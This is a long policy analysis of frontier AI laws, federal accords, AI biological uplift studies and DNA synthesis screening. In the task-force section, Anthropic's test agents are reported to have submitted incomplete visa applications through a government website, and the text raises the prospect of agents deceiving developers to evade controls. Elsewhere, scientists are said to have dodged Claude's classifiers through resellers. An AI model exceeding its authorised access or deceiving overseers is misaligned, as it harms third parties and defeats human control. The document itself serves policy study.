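New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally included a duty to prevent harm. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the act has no whistleblower provisions and requires no independent audits.

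Illinois Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, follows California on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents. It is also the first US law to make large developers hire an independent party for an annual audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the audit reports. Both states require an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the channel as an Illinois advance on California.

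According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit tests only whether a company complies with the act's framework requirements. An auditor could therefore find that a company tested every model as its framework promised, even if the tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. The audit is still useful, because without one outsiders might never learn that a company had skipped the tests.

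There may not be enough qualified auditors. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, told reporters that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. California's committee had thought the industry needed until 2030. Two other California bills of 2025 dealt with this problem. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. SB 813, in its 2025 version, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify models, and that certified developers gain a defence against some lawsuits. The defence would have encouraged developers to volunteer for inspection, but certifiers competing for their business would have had a reason to be lenient.

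Illinois's Attorney General can seek up to $3 million per violation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, so a hospital harmed by a developer's violation could not sue under either one.

The table shows how the EU and state duties divide. "Prevent" means the rule requires the developer to reduce the danger or carry out its own plan for doing so.

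| Rules | Publish | Report to an authority | Prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content | Model reports; serious incidents | Mitigate systemic risks; secure the model |
| California SB 53 | Framework; report on each new model | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risks | Follow its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework; report on each new model | Critical safety incidents | Follow its own framework |
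| Illinois SB 315 | Framework; report on each new model; audit results | Critical safety incidents | Follow its own framework, with annual audits from 2028 |

### How a company framework works

The state laws build on safety frameworks, which leading developers had already begun to write for themselves. In a safety framework, a company sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them and names the safeguards a model must have once it reaches one. One threshold in Anthropic's framework is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make a biological or similar weapon. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights.

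The hardest part of any framework is deciding what to do when a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause in that situation. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be no safer.

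This argument has some merit. If five companies are racing and one stops, the danger from the other four remains, and the one that stopped can no longer study the most capable models or influence how others build them. But the old pledge mattered most when competitors were close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to release a model too early. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead is much easier to keep. And because the policy is voluntary, Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant.

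Although the new policy weakened Anthropic's duty, it also commits the company to publish regular Risk Reports on its models and a roadmap for improving its safeguards, which give outsiders more to check. This trade suits people who trust public pressure more than they trust a company to stop itself.

State law did little to limit Anthropic's freedom to make this change. Under California's statute, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't need permission. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law in December 2025. The law requires Anthropic to follow that framework, so a more ambitious promise in another document isn't necessarily enforceable. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the binding document modest. However, the law also bans materially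 misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that publicly claims to follow a stricter policy while ignoring it could still face a penalty.

### Promises in Washington

No federal statute imposes comparable duties on frontier developers, so the state laws are the main binding American rules on all three dangers together. California's law gives way to any federal law that overrides it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the order nevertheless marked his administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, runs classified benchmarks for these tests.

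The order asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal publisher, reports that officials had earlier considered 90 days. The order does not require anyone to submit a model, and it expressly rules out using its provisions to create a licensing system. It mainly addresses cybersecurity, and covers biology mostly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body. The center's voluntary agreements with major developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

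The Mondaq analysis suggests that taking part may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks reputational damage and scrutiny on national security grounds. This view gained support on 12 June, ten days after the order, when the government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

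The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Anthropic on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, writes that the dispute highlighted the lack of a consistent regulatory framework. The government could impose severe consequences on a developer, but there was no published rule setting out beforehand how to avoid them.

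The next federal measure was again a promise. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company undertakes to do four things:

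- monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results.

The accord is broader than state law in some respects. Its promise on unintended access covers an agent's break-in at another company even if nobody is hurt, and it applies during training as well as after release. The outside audits should start a year before those in Illinois. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable. The same article notes that Microsoft's chief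 executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so the six companies could hire different auditors who look for different things.

On 3 December officials and the signatories agreed on deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that day. The deadlines make broken promises easier to notice but not easier to punish. The signatories accept in the accord that it may later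 make sense to turn its steps into law.

Such a promise can have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and California forbids frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an auditor might face a case under federal or California law, but one that openly abandoned the accord probably would not.

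### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its head. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the task force agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to a White House account reported by NDTV. These topics closely match the three dangers that California had written into law a year earlier.

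The task force plans to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. This would cover many of the near misses that California's definition leaves out. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force warned companies it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. But the White House account mentions no discussion of new laws or rules, and without a legal basis the task force can only ask companies to report.

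Clayton seems to want more than a request. In a television interview described in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said developers are responsible when their products hack websites. The article reports that the task force is considering mandatory reporting. Clayton's example was Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Nobody was injured, so California's reporting requirement would probably not have applied unless the agents had deceived Anthropic to get around its controls.

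Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, also raised verification, saying the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance and bring enforcement cases. That would answer two of the four questions the accord leaves open, but officials would need a binding rule to enforce.

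The task force has 120 days to submit its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* notes that it has meanwhile advised agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it will coordinate investigations and court cases that involve AI, set priorities for them and advise on legislation. The Justice Department's task force may make existing law more effective against people who misuse AI, but it places no new duty on developers.

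### China's inspections before launch

China has binding rules and verifies compliance, but the rules mostly target other harms. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. They have no computation or revenue threshold, so a small start-up with a public chatbot has duties that it would not have in California. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Officials can order a provider to correct violations or suspend its service.

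The assessment is mainly about content. A technical standard that guides it lists 31 risks, including threats to the political order, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. None specifically covers help with biological weapons or agents that exceed their authority. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese officials issued in September 2025, does discuss the misuse of knowledge about biological and other weapons and the loss of human control, but it is not binding.

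The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore test a powerful agent internally without the assessment. The measures do not govern what people abroad do with a Chinese open-weight model, and several of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

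## What AI adds to biological risk, and which models the rules miss

California's frontier law covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, which in practice means advice from a large general-purpose model. How much such advice helps is still uncertain, partly because the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Other AI systems also matter for biological risk, including specialised models that design DNA and proteins, and software that directs laboratory robots. The frontier laws leave out nearly all of the specialised models.

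### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better a person can do something with AI than with other available help. Measuring it requires at least two groups of similar people who attempt the same task, one with AI and the other with whatever they would otherwise have used, such as search engines and textbooks. Casagrande's demonstration had no comparison group, and he might have found a similar recipe in a library.

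Whether a study finds that an AI model adds to biological risk can depend on what the model is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people used the company's new model, Beam, and ten others used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Each person wrote a hypothetical plan for recreating a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant. Because no group worked without AI, the trial was better suited to the narrower question of whether Beam helps more than a model people can already use.

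That is a sensible question for a company deciding whether to release a model. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each new model may pass because it adds only a little help, while the total help available keeps growing.

In measuring what AI adds to biological risk, the choice of task matters as much as the choice of comparison. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, and a written test measures little of it.

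### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, and none with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

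The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet with AI tools blocked, or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers arranged for the models to run without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

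The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is far too small to show that AI helped or hindered.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The internet group's actual success rate left them only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 10 novices in 100 would succeed at a task with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with AI, but any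 number from 7 to 26 is plausible.

Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But its members became less convinced over the weeks that AI was helping, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

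Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a study in which forecasters judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 result makes a fivefold effect unlikely for novices using those models. Even the few who finished did not show that they could make a virus unaided, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate exercises.

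In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, cast doubt on whether the trial had confirmed, as some people thought, that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on a planning step that requires only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, of whom 12 completed the task, which made it look as though most had failed in the lab work.

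In the recount, only 29 people had started laboratory work with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in the original count. The models had frequently given wrong advice, so some failures that looked like poor laboratory technique may have been caused by that advice. But 41 per cent probably overstates how often the whole group would have succeeded with better advice, because the people who ended up with a workable plan may have been more able than the rest.

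Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If this is right, the 2025 trial understates what a novice could do with a current model. Finding out by how much would require repeating the laboratory work with newer models.

### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, the threshold mentioned earlier, covers help with known kinds of weapons for people with a basic technical education. CB-2 covers help for better-resourced teams that might develop novel weapons, which could be far more destructive. In its June 2026 system card, a safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not reached CB-2.

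Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that tests of the company's 2025 models clearly showed they could not meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. It therefore released Fable 5 with safeguards that block a wide range of dual-use biology questions.

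OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and it gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same designation in February 2026. The original decision was a precaution, so the designation does not measure uplift.

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of possible biological misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In the first case, researchers used a platform that hid their location, because Anthropic does not offer its service where they were. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute on making a virus more transmissible. The platform's developer responded by using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026,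 but the operator returned within days.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu. The classifiers kept the researcher on Anthropic's weaker models, which mostly helped with data analysis and study design. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, the company judged that the uplift was limited. A customer of another reseller used a stronger model, Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The remaining two cases concerned toxins and venom molecules. One of those researchers asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

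These cases are good evidence that scientists doing dangerous research want American models and will evade restrictions to get them. They provide little evidence that Claude made those scientists more capable, because nobody knows how they would have done without it. They also don't establish that anyone was trying to build weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate, since such work can also lead to vaccines.

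A law requiring developers to report biological misuse would face the same difficulty. It would have missed all five cases if it covered only known weapons plots, but if developers had to report every worrying conversation, the authorities would receive many reports about ordinary virology.

### Why the findings differ

The trial and the developers' warnings are compatible because they concern different people and tasks. The trial measured how well novices performed hands-on tasks. CB-2 is about capable teams that already have laboratories and training, and mainly need help with design, planning and interpreting results. Such teams can also recognise a wrong answer, which many of the novices could not. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with AI than with the internet alone, although graders judged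 none of the plans fully workable and the trial did not test whether participants could carry them out.

The novice trial also used models up to a year older than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI assessed in 2026. The two kinds of evidence rest on different standards of proof as well. Researchers running a trial assume that AI makes no difference unless the results contradict this, while a developer acting as a precaution assumes that its model may be dangerous and adds safeguards unless its tests rule that out. With the same ambiguous data, a researcher could correctly report no significant effect and a safety team could correctly decide to restrict the model.

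Companies also dispute what counts as added help. Several biosecurity experts who test chatbots for developers told The New York Times that the products had given them detailed and sometimes unprompted advice about weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". This matters for California's exception for public information, because each answer may be public and still be something a novice would not know to look for.

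The evidence is strong enough to justify legal duties to test models, filter dangerous requests and report serious misuse, which would impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small. It does not yet support the claim that a chatbot can enable an untrained person to make a pandemic virus. The least studied group is people with laboratory skills, who would need the least help to make one.

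### Models trained on biological data

A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Researchers use these models to develop vaccines and drugs. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites a RAND-led index that identified more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released worldwide since 2019.

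One family of these models, Evo, works with DNA much as a chatbot works with text. In 2025 a team led by Samuel King and Brian Hie, of the Arc Institute and Stanford University, used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Bacteriophages do not infect people and may one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

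The experiment showed that AI can design an entire working genome, though only for one of the simplest kinds of virus. Experts chose the goal, selected the designs and did the laboratory work, and about 95 per cent of the designs failed. The experiment does not show that anyone could do the same for a virus that infects people. Hie regards the technology as dual use. According to SFist, he thinks newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer but could also create new toxins.

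Evo 2's developers voluntarily excluded from its training data viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But they also released the model's weights, so another group could train it further on the excluded data, and the developers would have no way to stop them.

Until recently, people who lacked expertise could do little with such tools. Lee and colleagues tested whether seven leading general-purpose AI agents could choose and run the tools for them. Many agents scored around 80 per cent when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to choose one for a realistic project. The agents could also operate two specialised tools, but most were unreliable, often because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not consistently help.

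Closed models frequently refused these tasks or had their answers blocked, especially when the tasks involved viruses. A duty on the developer of a general-purpose agent can therefore indirectly limit access to biological tools that no law covers. Such a duty would not stop experts who can run the tools directly, or novices who use an open-weight agent whose safeguards someone has removed.

### Laboratories that software can direct

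Automation could weaken the other barrier, the need for people with laboratory skills. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, described connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The model proposed experiments, robots carried them out, and the results went back to the model for the next round. Over six rounds the companies ran more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent.

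People still prepared and loaded the materials, monitored the equipment and helped improve the protocol. The experiment also involved only one harmless protein, and machines could measure success quickly and cheaply. Robots are well suited to repeating a small reaction thousands of times, but much other laboratory work involves living cells, slow results and problems that somebody has to notice by eye.

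Smaller tests support the same conclusion. Leading models match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with programming. In a related laboratory test, an OpenAI model wrote a protocol and ran it on a robot, which assembled pieces of DNA. This replaced some human bench work, but the robot, materials and laboratory were already in place.

Customers can now rent such equipment. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a service Ginkgo launched in March 2026, where a scientist submits a protocol in plain language and an AI agent immediately quotes a price for running it. But the industry's experience suggests that automation has far to go. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, also reported by R&D World, only 1 per cent saw AI delivering value in the laboratory, against 54 per cent for regulatory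 paperwork.

A laboratory of this kind could check who its customers are and what they want to make, as a DNA supplier can. The frontier laws do not require these checks, because they bind developers of AI models and Ginkgo would be acting as a laboratory. If an agent sent Ginkgo a harmful protocol, those laws might impose duties on the agent's developer but would impose none on Ginkgo.

### One model against the legal thresholds

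Evo 2 illustrates how frontier laws miss biological models. A common estimate of the computation used to train a model is

**training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is one unit of training data, which for Evo 2 is a single letter of DNA. The factor of six arises because the model performs roughly two operations per parameter when it processes a token, and about four more when it adjusts its parameters afterwards. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens:

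6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

| Threshold | Operations | Evo 2's training computation |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, for models trained mainly on biological sequences (revoked) | 10²³ | 22 times the threshold |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 22 per cent of the threshold |
| California's definition of a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 2 per cent of the threshold |

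The formula is only approximate, particularly for a model with an unusual design like Evo 2's. But even if the true figure were four times as high, the model would still be below the EU's threshold.

A model that produces DNA sequences would probably fall outside the EU's duties on systemic risk even if it were trained with more computation. Those duties apply only to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, as a criterion for such models. The Commission can designate smaller models, but only if they are general-purpose. The AI Act also exempts models that people develop and use solely for scientific research.

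California's law also covers only general-purpose models, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues. The Arc Institute is a non-profit research organisation, and universities and small companies develop many other biological models. The White House accord doesn't cover these developers either, since its six signatories are all large technology companies.

In all these places, using Evo 2 to make a weapon would still be a crime, but the law does not require the developer to look for dangerous abilities before release or to tell anyone about them.

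### The biological threshold that Washington revoked

The United States briefly had a rule written for such models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a threshold of 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Companies with models above either threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of their safety tests.

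The lower figure made sense because biological models are specialised. A protein model learns only about proteins, so it needs far less computation than a chatbot, which must also learn language, programming and general knowledge. A threshold designed for chatbots would therefore miss a biological model even if it were among the most capable of its kind.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Arc released Evo 2 the following month. If the order had still been in force, the model would have been far above its biological threshold, although the order required "companies" to report and Arc, a non-profit, might have argued that it was exempt. No later federal rule has restored a threshold for biological models.

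The order would not have prevented much by itself, because it only required reports, and a company that had filed one could release its model. Most of the 1,100 biological tools were probably also too small to reach the threshold of 10²³ operations. Lowering it further would cover more of them, along with many academic projects that pose no danger.

The amount of computation used in training is an even poorer guide to danger for biological models than for general-purpose ones, because so much depends on the training data. A small model trained on experiments with dangerous viruses could be more worrying than a large one trained on plant genomes. A better rule would combine a low threshold for registration with closer review of models trained on specified kinds of hazardous data. Regulators would need biologists to keep the list of hazardous data up to date, and a way to learn what data a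 laboratory had used.

### The July 2026 policy on dangerous research

Biology has its own oversight, which might cover some of what AI law omits. On 28 July 2026 the White House released a policy on high-risk life-science research that applies across the federal government. It replaces rules built around a limited list of pathogens with a test based on what the research might cause. Cobb (2026) summarises the policy in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for FASEB, a federation of American biology societies.

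The policy prohibits federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research falls into this category if it involves a biological agent or toxin, could have significant negative consequences for society, and seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an eradicated one. The policy also bars collaboration on such research with "foreign entities of concern" and restricts collaboration with partners in countries whose safety oversight falls below American standards.

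Verification is stronger than in most AI rules. Scientists and their institutions must attest that proposed work does not meet the definition, and each institution that receives federal life-science funding must set up a review body. An independent national board is to serve all federal agencies. To enforce the policy, the executive order behind it provides for bans of up to five years on federal life-science funding. Coverage is weaker, because the requirements are conditions on public money and a company that pays for its own research can stay outside them.

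It is unclear whether the policy covers work done only on a computer. Suppose a professor with a federal grant trains a model to predict which changes would make a virus spread more easily, but never handles the virus. The definition begins with work "with a biological agent or toxin", which most naturally means the physical agent or toxin. But officials could argue that the project seeks one of the seven outcomes. If a colleague then used federal money to make the altered virus, there would be little doubt that the ban applied.

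The government's 2024 policy on dual-use research encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could enable the design of dangerous biological agents, but did not require them to. Under the 2026 policy, the independent board was due by 26 October and the agencies' guidance by 25 November. The guidance is the natural place for the agencies to say whether designing a biological agent counts as working with one.

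Even a broad reading would leave large gaps. It would cover the professor's project but not the same model built by a private company, or the later use of its published weights by someone with no federal grant. The scientists in Anthropic's first case were working in countries where the company does not offer its service, so American funding rules would affect them only if they had an American partner or grant. Cobb also notes that institutions and lead scientists are initially responsible for identifying research that might be dangerous. For a computational project, they would have to judge how dangerous a design was before anyone had made it.

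## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A dangerous genome on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material. Most laboratories order long stretches of DNA from a supplier, which builds the molecule from the sequence they send and ships it. Screening these orders works the same way whether the design came from a chatbot, a published paper or one of the specialised biological models that the frontier laws leave out. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse, although AI now affects nearly every stage of developing a biological weapon.

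### How a supplier checks an order

In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes how synthesis screening works at companies like his. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", the supplier looks into who the customer is, where they work and what they want the material for, and then decides whether to make it.

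A match doesn't show bad intent, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need pathogen genes too. The customer check has to distinguish them from people with no good reason to want the material. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name and the address of a London house to order a 78-letter piece of the smallpox virus's genome, which has about 185,000 letters. A basic check on the customer could have shown that the company did not exist. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that scientists had advised the reporter on making the piece as harmless as possible.

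The sequence check depends on the quality of the supplier's list and software. Companies have drawn up their lists independently, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that a customer could therefore try several companies, hoping that one would not flag the order. AI-redesigned sequences have also exposed a weakness in screening software, which developers have since patched. A rule that only required suppliers to screen would achieve little if nobody tested how well they did it.

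### Two decades of voluntary checks

Concern about mail-order DNA predates modern AI. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA, without starting from live virus. Some suppliers then began to screen orders. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory common standards and proposed that the government tie research funding to the use of compliant suppliers. According to Epstein and colleagues, an interagency group preferred voluntary guidelines because officials could update them easily and would not need to build a regulator.

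Five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, with a shared screening protocol. In 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* gives the argument for this approach, which is that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology advances. But the voluntary guidance was also slow to change, and HHS did not finish a new version until 2023. That version, HHS (2023), recommended that screening expand over time from listed organisms to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The guidance was still voluntary, and a supplier could save money by ignoring it. Gammack says that providers who skip screening may win the order.

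In April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal life-science funding, as the health department's preparedness agency (ASPR) explains in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. (OSTP is the White House science office.) Funded researchers could buy DNA, and machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework. Suppliers were to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, from 26 April 2025 and sequences of at least 50 from 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

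Verification was the framework's main weakness. Suppliers could choose their own screening software, according to *Providers* (2025), a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Companies making DNA synthesis machines could attest to their own compliance, either on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency, according to the center's companion guide, *Manufacturers* (2024).

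On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline. As the October 2026 date for the stricter stage approached, suppliers still did not know what to expect. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

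### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) only from certified suppliers.

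To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Old records could help investigators trace a buyer whose order raised no concern at the time.

NIST's role is the biggest change from 2024. The agency will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screening systems and suppliers by trying to get past them. Screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Under the old framework, reporting was up to the supplier, and Epstein and colleagues observe that companies find it difficult to report their customers to the police.

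Without controls, benchtop machines could let a laboratory avoid suppliers altogether. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, but NSTM-6 also requires them to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions NIST has verified.

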